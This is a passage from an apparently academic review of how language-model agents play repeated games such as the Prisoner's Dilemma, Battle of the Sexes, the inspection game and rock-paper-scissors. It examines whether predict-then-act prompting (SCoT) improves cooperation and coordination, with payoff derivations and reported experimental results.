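The effect may also depend on what people believe about their partner. Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 people play single rounds of several games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 56% cooperated when a human made the partner's decision and 49% when they knew that ChatGPT did. In a game about choosing the same option, the share who made the most common choice, which was the easiest to match, fell from 69% to 60%. But not knowing whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding did not lower participants' earnings. Akata and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, so they probably treated GPT-4 roughly as they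 would have treated a person. Someone who knows they are dealing with an AI agent might be less willing to coordinate with it, whatever its prompt.

People can still cooperate when they know their partner is an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 234 people, most of whom played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against GPT-5.2. After every round there was an 80% chance that the game would continue, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate with GPT-5.2, and in 84% when they could chat with it before each game. This increase is far larger than SCoT's effect on joint cooperation, although the two studies measure different things. GPT-5.2 also cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always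 defected first, so a prompt that makes the model more cooperative has little left to improve.

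## From prediction to choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

SCoT, which prompts a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, made GPT-4 a better partner in the Battle of the Sexes but changed little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of this difference comes from the second step, when the model uses its prediction to choose a move. Whether the prediction affects that choice depends on the game and on how far ahead the player looks.

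### The best reply to a forecast

Call the forecast of the partner's next move b, and let u(a, b) be the points a player earns this round by choosing move a if the forecast is right. The one-round rule is then:

chosen move = the a that makes u(a, b) largest

Kang uses a version of SCoT that puts this formula almost directly into words. Once the model has forecast a move, the prompt tells it to "imagine the outcome for both of your possible actions", compare the results, and choose what is best for itself in this round. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, the rule gives player 1 these answers:

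| Forecast | Points from each move | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the Sexes: partner picks football** | football 10, ballet 0 | football |
| **Battle of the Sexes: partner picks ballet** | football 0, ballet 7 | ballet |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: partner cooperates** | cooperate 8, defect 10 | defect |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: partner defects** | cooperate 0, defect 5 | defect |

In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply to any forecast is to match it, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so a player who chooses the best reply doesn't need a forecast. Defecting is still best when the player is uncertain about the partner. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 8p points on average and defecting earns 5 + 5p, which is at least 2 points more for every p.

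In the Battle of the Sexes, a player's best move can depend on how uncertain it is about its partner's move, and a one-word forecast leaves out some of that uncertainty. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 55% chance that the partner will pick ballet. Ballet is the most likely move, and the best reply to it is also ballet, which earns 0.55 × 7 = 3.85 points on average, while football would earn 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. A player who replies only to its best guess therefore gives way to its partner slightly too often, although the loss disappears as the forecasts become more certain.

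### What looking ahead changes

The rule counts only the points from the current round. In a repeated game, a move can also affect what the partner does later, so cooperation can be worthwhile even for a player who cares only about its own points.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the player defects once and always defecting after that. Let δ be how much a point in the next round is worth to the player compared with a point now. If the player values all points equally but the game may stop after any round, δ is the chance that there will be another round.

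A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 8 points in every round:

8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects earns 10 points now and 5 in every later round, because both sides defect from then on:

10 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 10 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sums by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 5δ, or 8 ≥ 10 − 5δ, so δ must be at least 0.4.

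A player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 3 points in each later round. At δ = 0.4, the discounted later losses add up to exactly 2 points. This threshold requires little patience, since a game with a 40% chance of continuing after each round lasts fewer than two rounds on average. Kang derives the same threshold for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and −5. These are Akata and colleagues' payoffs with 5 points subtracted from each, so the incentives are the same in both games.

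Looking ahead also helps in a game with a known end, if the partner follows grim trigger. Over ten rounds, a player who cooperates nine times and defects in the last round earns 9 × 8 + 10 = 82 points, while one who defects from the start earns 10 + 9 × 5 = 55. The argument that cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first applies only if the partner also plans to defect at the end.

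The calculation depends on how the partner would respond to a defection, which a forecast of the next move leaves out. A partner who always cooperates and a partner who plays grim trigger will both cooperate for as long as the player does, so the correct forecast is the same for both. But the best plan is to defect in every round against the first, for 10 points a round, and to cooperate with the second.

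Forecasts therefore matter in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they predict the partner's strategy. When δ = 0.75, a player who cooperates until the partner defects earns 7 points more against grim trigger than a player who always defects. Against a partner who always defects, the same plan earns 5 points less, because the player cooperates in the first round while the partner defects. If these are the only two possibilities, the plan is worth trying when the chance of grim trigger is at least 5/12, or about 42%.

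### Forecasting a strategy instead of a move

Kang's theory of players who forecast strategies builds on a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer published in 1993. The theorem applies to players who update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) and always make the exact best reply to those beliefs. If the players' initial beliefs don't rule out what actually happens, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

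Language models fit the second requirement badly, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Kang also cites *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) as evidence that models' decisions often don't follow from the probabilities they state. Kang therefore replaces the exact best reply with posterior sampling, which works like this:

1. The agent has a list of strategies that its partner might be following, each with a probability.
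2. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that fit the partner's moves and lowers the others.
3. It draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities.
4. It treats that strategy as the truth and picks the best plan against it for the rest of the game.

When the agent is unsure, drawing a single strategy lowers its expected payoff. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Kang shows that the expected loss is no larger than the chance that two separate draws would produce different strategies. If the agent assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, the limit is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02, so the randomness has little effect once the evidence clearly favors one strategy.

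Kang proves that players who do this in an infinitely repeated game eventually behave almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result requires four conditions:

- Each player's list is finite and includes the strategy that the partner is actually following.
- The moves that players see eventually rule out every listed strategy that would call for a different plan.
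- Players carry out the plans they select.
- The stage game does not belong to a class in which learning about a partner and replying well to it conflict. Rock-paper-scissors is Kang's example of an excluded game.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so two players could satisfy all of the theorem's conditions and never cooperate.

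The second condition is also hard to meet in this game. While both players cooperate, an agent can't tell whether its partner is playing grim trigger or cooperating unconditionally, even though the best responses to the two are opposite. An agent that sometimes drew "always cooperates" as its partner's strategy would defect in those rounds and might provoke punishment it had not foreseen. Kang avoids the problem by leaving unconditional cooperation off the lists of eight strategies used to check the conditions.

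The first condition is hard to meet when the partner is also a posterior sampler. Kang points out that how such a partner learns and chooses is fixed from the start, so it counts as a single strategy, however much its moves vary. But that strategy would still have to be on the list, and the lists contain simple rules such as grim trigger or "cooperate and defect in turn". Kang's check covers an easier case, in which the partner follows the cooperative rule on the list.

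### Why one-step players reach only the stage game's equilibrium

Kang gives a short proof that SCoT players settle into an equilibrium of the stage game. The proof assumes that every player uses SCoT, always giving the same best reply to the move it rates most likely, and that each player learns to predict the course of play.

SCoT players of this kind never choose at random, so the history of the game determines each player's next move. As the players learn, the probability each assigns to its partner's true next move approaches 1. Once this probability passes one half, the true move is the one each player considers most likely, so both forecasts are correct. Each player then makes the best reply to the other's actual move, so the two play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in that round and every later one.

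In the Battle of the Sexes, the players therefore eventually match in every round, whether on football, ballet or a mixture of the two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect from the first round, because the rule selects defection before the players have learned anything. The proof fails if a partner chooses at random. If a partner picks football 60% of the time, football is always the most likely move, but predicting it is wrong in 40% of rounds.

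An appendix to Kang's paper presents SCoT as a special case of posterior sampling. The forecast is the model's single best guess at a temperature near 0, but at a higher temperature it is a random draw from the model's beliefs about the next move, which makes SCoT a posterior sampler that looks one round ahead. Kang adds that the second step could maximize the value of all future rounds instead of the points in this one. So a SCoT player is short-sighted because the question after the prediction is about the current round, not because it predicts first.

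### Qwen 3.5 in five games

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from early 2026, in self-play. One pair of agents used the base prompt, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. Another used SCoT, and a third used posterior sampling. Each pair played every game 20 times. Each run had 200 guaranteed rounds, then a 75% chance of continuing after each further round. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

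Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, the games included three modelled on markets and aid. In Promo, two brands choose between a regular price, a discount and a price war. In Samaritan, a helper decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work. In Lemons, a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

Kang first counted how often the pairs' moves matched any equilibrium. SCoT and posterior sampling both scored 100% in all five games, while the base prompt scored 100% in four and 0% in Lemons. This measure is lenient, since joint defection and joint cooperation both count as successes in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

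In the second experiment, the prompt described a specific cooperative strategy and told the agent to strongly expect its partner to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy was to cooperate, answer a defection with three rounds of defection, and then cooperate again. Kang measured how often the pair's moves followed the cooperative pattern. The base prompt and SCoT scored 0% in every game, while posterior sampling scored at least 99.5%.

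A third experiment removed the payoffs from the prompt, so agents had to learn them from noisy rewards. The table gives the share of late rounds in which pairs followed the cooperative pattern in the second and third experiments.

| Game | Posterior sampling, payoffs known | Base prompt, payoffs unknown | SCoT, payoffs unknown | Posterior sampling, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the Sexes** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
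| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| **Promo** | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| **Samaritan** | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| **Lemons** | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

SCoT also lost some reliability on the lenient measure when the agents didn't know the payoffs, without which a forecast is of limited use. It fell to 70.9% in Promo, where the base prompt still scored 100%, and to 60.0% in Samaritan, where the base prompt scored 69.1%.

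The Prisoner's Dilemma results with known payoffs match the one-round rule's prediction. No SCoT pair cooperated jointly in any scored round, although the prompt described a partner who would cooperate and punish defection. The chance of another round was never below 75%, well above the 40% needed to make cooperation worthwhile against grim trigger.

The success of posterior sampling is weaker evidence about Qwen itself, because in that condition the model only names the strategy it thinks its partner is following. Code then simulates each possible reply to that strategy, adds up the points, and makes the move. In the second experiment, the prompt also specified which strategy to expect. If the model repeated that name, the code could work out the cooperative reply without further help. The experiment is good evidence that looking ahead produces cooperation once an agent expects a partner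 who rewards cooperation. It doesn't show that Qwen can look ahead when prompted to, because no condition had the model itself compare long-term plans.

The Battle of the Sexes result is harder to explain. Every move in the game's cooperative patterns is the best reply within the round, so Kang calculates that players can follow them without giving any weight to the future. A SCoT player who believed the prompt would forecast the pattern's prescribed option and then match it. Two such players would score 100%, but the SCoT pairs scored 0%. Short-sightedness can't be the reason. The agents may have ignored what the prompt told them to expect, or settled on a different sequence of matches. Either way, the contrast between SCoT and posterior sampling reflects more than a difference in how far ahead they look.

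### GPT-4 and a partner that defects once

In the Prisoner's Dilemma games that Akata and colleagues ran, GPT-4 with the base prompt cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. It did the same with a copy of itself, and each copy earned 80 points. If GPT-4 had followed the one-round rule, it would have defected in every round.

The most revealing partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, earned nothing, and then defected for the rest of the game. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10. A game between GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 went similarly. The older model defected twice and cooperated in the other eight rounds, seven of them after GPT-4 had started defecting, and finished with 23 points.

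GPT-4 remained this unforgiving under most changes to the prompt. When the researchers varied the option letters and the units, joint cooperation with the program stayed at or below 10% of rounds in all but two combinations, both using coins. GPT-4 was a little more forgiving with Claude 2. As player 1, it defected in 70% of rounds and scored 43 points, which is possible only if it cooperated in two rounds when Claude 2 defected. It must therefore have cooperated at least once after seeing a defection.

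To test whether GPT-4 had simply failed to realize that the program would go back to cooperating, the researchers told it in advance. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. In another version, they told it that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again. The last row of the table is an illustration that assumes GPT-4 defected only in round two.

| What GPT-4 knew about the program | GPT-4's moves | GPT-4's points | Program's points |
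|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing beyond the history** | cooperated once, then defected | 90 | 10 |
| **It will defect once and otherwise cooperate** | defected throughout | 95 | 5 |
| **It can make mistakes** | cooperated again (supposing a single defection, in round two) | 74 | 74 |

The advance warning gave GPT-4 a perfect forecast of all ten rounds. GPT-4 responded in the best possible way, both by the one-round rule and for a player who looks ahead. The program's moves were fixed, so defecting could not reduce its future cooperation. The better forecast made GPT-4 slightly less cooperative, so predict-then-act prompts may not promote cooperation in general.

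Learning that the partner makes mistakes has the opposite effect on a player who looks ahead. If a defection may have been an accident, it is weaker evidence of what the partner will do next, and responding with permanent defection gives up 3 points per round for little reason. Akata and colleagues took the idea from an experiment in which people playing games with no fixed end forgave more readily when they knew that others' moves could go wrong. In ten rounds against this program, forgiving a single defection would lower GPT-4's score by 16 points but raise the pair's total from 100 to 148.

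GPT-4 acted much like a grim-trigger player, but without working out the value of future rounds, the calculation that justifies the strategy. Akata and colleagues found that it did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round, whereas people cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Its partners could still benefit from making that calculation. Against base GPT-4, the program that always cooperated earned 80 points and the one that always defected earned 55, so a partner who followed the one-round rule and always defected would have earned 25 points fewer than one who always cooperated.

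### More cooperation than the rule allows

If SCoT had made GPT-4 play each round as if it were the only one, GPT-4 would always have defected, and joint cooperation with people would have fallen to zero. In the experiment with 195 participants, joint cooperation rose slightly. The evidence for the rise is weak, and part of it may come from the participants' behaviour. But even an unchanged rate would be inconsistent with constant defection, unless GPT-4 without SCoT never cooperated either.

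GPT-4 may have made a forecast and then failed to choose the best reply. It did this in the Battle of the Sexes when it predicted ballet and still chose football, and the same failure here would fit the inconsistency between beliefs and decisions that Kang describes. But while random errors in choosing a reply would produce some cooperation, they wouldn't explain why GPT-4 cooperated more than it did with the base prompt.

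The prompt may also have led GPT-4 to match its partner's predicted move. SCoT had this effect in the Battle of the Sexes, where matching is the best response. If GPT-4 did the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would cooperate whenever it predicted cooperation. It would then resume cooperating with a participant who defected once and returned to cooperation, which the base version hardly ever did. Doing so even occasionally could increase the number of rounds in which both sides cooperate.

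The same behaviour would be rational for a player who cares somewhat about the partner's points. Suppose GPT-4 values each point its partner earns at w times one of its own. If it expects cooperation, cooperating is worth 8 + 8w and defecting is worth 10, so it should cooperate when w is at least 0.25. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth 10w and defecting is worth 5 + 5w, so it should cooperate only when w is at least 1. For any w between 0.25 and 1, the best reply is to match the partner's expected move, so the forecast matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma as it does in the Battle of the Sexes. Such a preference is plausible, since the prompt contains no instruction to maximize one's own points. However, after the advance warning GPT-4 expected nine rounds of cooperation and defected in all of them, which is evidence against it.

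In a faint parallel, Kang's SCoT pairs of Qwen agents never followed the cooperative pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt listed the payoffs, but did so in 15% of late rounds when it omitted them. Without the numbers, a model that expects cooperation isn't shown that defection earns 2 points more. This suggests that SCoT can encourage cooperation when the model doesn't compare the payoffs, and that a model better at arithmetic might cooperate less with the same prompt, much as later reasoning models often defect more.

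Pairing a SCoT player with the program that defects once could separate these explanations. A player that follows the one-round rule would defect in all ten rounds, while one that matches its forecasts would return to cooperation soon after the program does. Akata and colleagues included SCoT in their grid of Battle of the Sexes games but not in their Prisoner's Dilemma grid.

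## Whether the predictions have to be accurate

GPT-4 could forecast the alternating program's moves before SCoT got it to act on those forecasts. Sohail and colleagues tested SCoT on newer models in two games where the other player is much harder to predict, and scored both the forecasts and the play. In one of the games, SCoT raised the payoffs of every model tested, including one whose forecasts were less accurate than guessing.

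### An employee and an inspector

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. These are the employee's points:

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | 50 | 0 |
| **Employee shirks** | 0 | 50 |

The employee's best reply is to work if it expects an inspection and to shirk if it doesn't. The language models always played the employee, for 150 rounds, and the prompt included a record of the last ten rounds. Each model played about 50 games with the base prompt and 50 with SCoT, except GPT-5, which played 100 games with the base prompt only. Sohail and colleagues also had 67 people play.

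The employer was an algorithm that imitates how people played in an earlier study. It keeps a running estimate of how often the employee works, and inspects more often when that estimate is low. It also uses its own past moves to estimate what the employee expects, and adds some randomness. An employee who always shirks will therefore soon face frequent inspections.

| Player | Points per round, base prompt | Points per round, SCoT | Forecasts with SCoT | Rounds in which it switched, with SCoT |
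|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance | 22% |
| **DeepSeek** | 18.0 | 25.1 | no better than chance | 39% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance | 70% |

GPT-5 earned 26.6 points without SCoT, and people earned about 27. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with SCoT differed significantly from people.

### How poor forecasts can raise payoffs

Against each move by the employer, exactly one of the employee's two options wins the round. An employee who flips a coin therefore wins half of all rounds, whatever the employer does, and averages 25 points. All three models did far worse than this with the base prompt. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%. They almost never changed their choice, and the models kept shirking after the employer had learned to inspect.

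With SCoT, DeepSeek worked in 40% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 47%. DeepSeek gained 7.1 points, which brought it almost exactly to the coin-flip average. Gemini gained 8.2 points but still fell short of that average. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 points, of which the first 6.5 brought it up to the average and only the other 2.8 required forecasts better than chance.

Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better prediction of the opponent. In one sense this is true of all three models, because a player that always shirks is acting as if it forecast "no inspection" every time. For DeepSeek, that forecast would have been right in only about 36% of rounds. But random guesses would have been an improvement too, and the more important change was probably that the forecasts varied. A model that forecasts an inspection after seeing several will choose to work. The employer then comes to expect work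 and inspects less, so the model's next forecasts favour shirking. Prompting the models to mix their choices at random would show how much of the gain requires forecasting, but the study did not test this.

Groups of players that switched more often tended to earn more. The correlation across the eight groups was 0.74, although with so few groups the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) had 122 people play the same game against a similar algorithm. They explain that switching raises payoffs because an employee who works leads the employer to expect more work and inspect less, which makes the next round a good time to shirk. The people who relied most on this kind of influence earned the most.

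The same feedback makes the accuracy scores harder to interpret. The employer moves against any pattern it detects, so forecasts that follow a pattern will be wrong more than half the time. Gemini's low accuracy may reflect how easily the algorithm anticipated it as well as how badly it predicted.

### Who chose the move

It is unclear whether the models chose their own moves under SCoT. In the Methods, Sohail and colleagues write that the models predicted the opponent's choice "before making their choice". But in a figure caption, they describe the prediction as the input for selecting the rational choice, which sounds as if code looked up the best reply.

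The scores fit both descriptions. A player that always gives the best reply to its forecast wins exactly the rounds it forecasts correctly, so:

average points = 50 × share of correct forecasts

Dividing the SCoT payoffs by 50 gives 55.6% of rounds won for GPT-4.1, 50.2% for DeepSeek and 44.8% for Gemini, which is consistent with forecast accuracy above, at and below chance, respectively. Either code made the moves or the models followed their forecasts closely. If code made the moves, the study measures how useful a forecast is when the model doesn't choose the reply itself.

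The reported effect sizes, between 5.3 and 6.3 standard deviations, are enormous by the standards of psychology because 50 runs of one model at temperature 0 hardly differ from each other. They don't mean that SCoT would help a new model or a new game nearly as much.

### Fitting formulas to the choices

Sohail and colleagues also asked what kind of reasoning would produce the choices they saw. They fitted several formulas to each group's moves. The simplest, reinforcement learning, repeats whatever has earned points and ignores the employer. The next, fictitious play, tracks the probability q that the employer will not inspect:

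new q = q + η × (x − q)

x is 1 if the employer did not inspect in the last round and 0 if it did, and η sets how fast the estimate q moves. With η = 0.3, one inspection lowers q from 0.5 to 0.35. Working is then worth 50 − 100q = 15 points more than shirking. A third formula, influence play, adds a term for how the employee's last move changed what the employer expects.

With the base prompt, reinforcement learning fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, and no learning formula fitted Gemini better than a constant rate of working. With SCoT, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best, and influence play fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini best. Influence play was also the best fit for people and GPT-5.

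The researchers interpret this as a shift toward more sophisticated reasoning about the opponent, but their own check weakens the first half of the comparison. Players simulated from the reinforcement-learning fits worked in 59% to 66% of rounds, while the language models had worked in under 5%. Reinforcement learning fit best among the candidates, but it did not describe what the language models did. The fits for SCoT reproduced the models' behaviour much better.

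Even there, a close fit doesn't imply good predictions. Influence play, the most sophisticated of the three formulas, fitted Gemini, whose forecasts were worse than chance. SCoT also prompts a model to forecast the employer's move, so it is not surprising that a formula containing such a forecast describes the model's choices.

### Rock-paper-scissors

The result was less favourable in the second game, rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 40 rounds against an algorithm of order 0, 1 or 2, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1. Only DeepSeek used both prompts, playing more than 560 games with each.

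SCoT made no significant difference to DeepSeek's average payoff, but it did change which opponents DeepSeek did well against. DeepSeek's payoff fell by 0.23 points per round for each step up in the opposing algorithm's order with the base prompt, and by 0.12 with SCoT. If the averages were equal and the declines were straight lines, SCoT lowered DeepSeek's payoff by about 0.12 points per round against the simplest algorithm and raised it by the same amount against the most sophisticated one.

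The best-fitting formula changed in the opposite direction from the inspection game. With the base prompt, DeepSeek's choices best fitted a formula in which the player adjusts its order of reasoning to the opponent. With SCoT, they best fitted fictitious play, in which the player always reasons one step ahead. A prompt for a single forecast of the next move may encourage only one step of reasoning. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the prompt was too vague for a smaller model in this game.

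GPT-5, without SCoT, earned more than people and both versions of DeepSeek at every level, and it was the only player to do better as the algorithm became more sophisticated. But GPT-5 runs that matched their reasoning to the opponent in more rounds did not earn reliably more, and the same was true of people.

*Neural correlates of economic game playing* classes both games as competitive, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, so none of these gains is a gain in cooperation. SCoT did make the models work more often in the inspection game, but working earned them points only when the employer was checking.

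### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In Sohail and colleagues' study, poor forecasts went with better play. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse, good forecasts with poor play, and argue that tests of theory of mind for language models are broken because they measure only the forecasts. They score literal and functional theory of mind separately:

- **Literal theory of mind** (predicting the partner): the share of the partner's moves that the model forecasts correctly.
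- **Functional theory of mind** (adapting to the partner): regret, or the points that the best possible play against this partner would have earned minus the points the model did earn.

They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that always plays the best reply to the model's forecasts. If this player's regret is low and the model's own regret is high, the forecasts were good enough and the model failed to use them.

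The first test was rock-paper-scissors against a partner that plays the same move for 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret (the points it lost per round compared with perfect play) would have been 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, close to the 1 expected from random play. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, calls this mismatch between prediction and play the knowing-doing gap.

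Riemer and colleagues then tried SCoT, along with other prompts, in rock-paper-scissors and in the Battle of the Sexes and Prisoner's Dilemma with Akata and colleagues' payoffs. Their version puts the model's forecast into the prompt and asks which option is best for the model in this round. The model must answer with only the option, so it cannot compare outcomes in writing. They obtained the forecast either by having the model write an answer or by comparing the probabilities it gave to each possible next word.

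The table shows Llama 3 70B's regret per round with partners that never change their move, and its forecast accuracy in parentheses. In the last column, the prompt included the partner's actual next move.

| Game | Base prompt | SCoT, written forecast | SCoT, forecast from probabilities | Told the partner's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | 0.44 (72%) | 0.26 (64%) | 0.38 (93%) | 0.24 |
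| **Battle of the Sexes** | 1.39 (85%) | 1.61 (85%) | 3.44 (89%) | 1.34 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 (82%) | 0.55 (78%) | 0.80 (88%) | 0.84 |

In all three games, the forecasts taken from probabilities were more accurate than the written ones, but the model played worse with them. This was clearest in the Battle of the Sexes, where accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher than with the base prompt but regret more than doubled. Assuming the two fixed partners came up equally often, the share of rounds in which the model failed to match its partner's choice rose from 14–20% to 34–49%. If the model had always played the best reply to the same forecasts, regret would have fallen to 0.80.

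In rock-paper-scissors, SCoT with written forecasts lowered prediction accuracy from 72% to 64% but still improved play. For the larger Mistral Large 2, it slightly improved both accuracy and play in every game.

Improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to be interpreted differently, because defecting is always best against a partner that never changes its move. A player then has regret only when it cooperates, so SCoT lowered Llama 3's regret from 1.00 to 0.55 by making it defect more.

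### When the model knows the answer

In the last column of the table, Llama 3 knew exactly what its partner would do, so it didn't have to predict anything. It still played hardly better in the Battle of the Sexes than with the base prompt. Asking it to "maximize your points received" lowered its regret from 1.34 to 0.79. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs or the partner had a regret of 0.21.

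Riemer and colleagues looked for the cause by removing parts of this last prompt. Without the history of play, regret in rock-paper-scissors rose from 0.15 to 1.28, which is worse than random choice, even though the prompt still contained the payoffs and the partner's next move. Removing only the payoffs lowered regret to 0.10. Llama 3 seems to have relied on what had succeeded in earlier rounds instead of using the payoffs to work out its reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing either part helped, so the length of the prompt may also have confused the model.

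Examples of the missing step, reasoning from a forecast to a best reply, helped in two of the games. With three short examples in the prompt, Llama 3's regret fell to 0.12 in rock-paper-scissors and to 0.53 in the Battle of the Sexes, but it rose to 2.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Forecasts can also be wrong without doing harm. Riemer and colleagues cite research on decisions in which some prediction errors matter much more than others. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no error matters. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 loses 10 points by wrongly expecting ballet and 7 by wrongly expecting football, though both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

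### Partners that respond

Riemer and colleagues repeated the tests with partners that react to the model's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, the partner copied the model's last move, as in tit for tat. In rock-paper-scissors, it played the move that would have beaten the model's last one. The table gives regret per round with the base prompt and then with SCoT, using forecasts from probabilities.

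| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 1.22 → 1.30 | 1.48 → 1.26 | 1.07 → 1.67 |
| **Mistral Large 2** | 1.06 → 0.90 | 2.17 → 2.02 | 2.58 → 2.67 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 1.17 → 1.11 | 1.38 → 2.45 | 2.77 → 2.76 |

SCoT brought no consistent benefit. Riemer and colleagues note that forecasts were also much less accurate with these partners, so the agents could fail both at predicting the partner's move and at choosing a good response.

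The Prisoner's Dilemma column is the most relevant to cooperation. Two players who keep defecting against each other earn 5 points each per round instead of 8, a regret of about 3. Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 had regret close to that with either prompt, and SCoT made Mixtral clearly worse. One would expect this from a prompt that covers only the current round.

One reasoning model played better than its stated predictions would have allowed, the reverse of the usual gap. In rock-paper-scissors with fixed partners, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.07, though it predicted the partner correctly only 64% of the time when asked. Playing the best replies to those predictions would have raised its regret to 0.54 per round. The model was not basing its moves on the predictions it gave when asked, so a prompt that tied its moves to them could have made its play worse.

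### A newer model with a harder opponent

Riemer and colleagues' fixed partners are trivial to predict, so they mainly expose failures to act on predictions. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used opponents that learn. In their repeated hide-and-seek game, the seeker wins a round by choosing the same option as the opponent, and the hider wins by choosing the other option. The winner of each round gains a point and the loser loses one. Each match lasts 50 rounds.

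The predict-then-act prompt requires the model to estimate the opponent's strategy, forecast its next move and work out the best reply before moving. Against an order-2 opponent, the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match, equivalent to winning 4.5 more rounds. As seeker, GPT-5.4 gained 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The same kind of prompt made an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, play much worse against an opponent that repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one. Its score fell by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, or about 13 and 16 rounds out of 50. The size of the drop is uncertain because the runs also differed in other settings and the hider's instructions were ambiguous.

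Xie and colleagues then tested inferring the opponent's beliefs separately from using them. When they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67%. When they asked it to infer those beliefs before forecasting, its forecasts did not clearly improve. Llama 3 had often failed to use a correct prediction, whereas GPT-5.4 used correct information well but had more trouble obtaining it. Forecast accuracy therefore matters more for a model like GPT-5.4 than for the models on which researchers first tried SCoT.

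## What happens when every player predicts the others

In one round of the Battle of the Sexes, Player 1 chooses football and Player 2 chooses ballet, so they fail to coordinate. Each then expects the other to repeat its last move and switches to match it, so Player 1 chooses ballet, Player 2 chooses football, and they fail again. If both keep predicting this way, they swap events every round and never earn a point. If only Player 1 predicts and Player 2 stays with ballet, they coordinate in the next round.

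| Player 1 / Player 2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both predict** | football / ballet | ballet / football | football / ballet | ballet / football |
| **Only Player 1 predicts** | football / ballet | ballet / ballet | ballet / ballet | ballet / ballet |

Spotting the pattern doesn't help if both players spot it at the same time. After round three, Player 1 can see that Player 2 alternates, so it predicts that Player 2 will choose football next and chooses football too. Player 2 uses the same logic to predict ballet and chooses ballet, so their choices again fail to match.

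The game is the same for both players, and in round one each chose its own favourite. If both then follow the same rule, with no randomness, they will both insist or both give in, however clever the rule is. They can match only if something makes them behave differently. The names or order of the options can do this, as they probably did for the two SCoT players that matched in every round. Chance can do it too. If each player flips a coin after a miss to decide whether to switch, exactly one of them switches half the time, and they miss one more round on average before they match.

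### Matched and mismatched orders

A difference in the players' order of reasoning can also break the symmetry. Mu and colleagues argue that two agents coordinate best when their orders differ by exactly one. Each agent assumes that its partner is one order below it, so in such a pair, called matched, the higher-order agent is right about its partner. Two agents of the same order are mismatched, as are agents of orders 0 and 2, because neither agent is right about the other.

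Their simplest test is a repeated game with two options, A and B. Both agents earn 5 points if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. As in the Battle of the Sexes, exactly one agent has to switch after a miss. The three orders respond to a miss like this:

- An order-0 agent takes its partner's last move as given, so it switches.
- An order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner to switch, so it stays.
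- An order-2 agent expects an order-1 partner to stay, so it switches.

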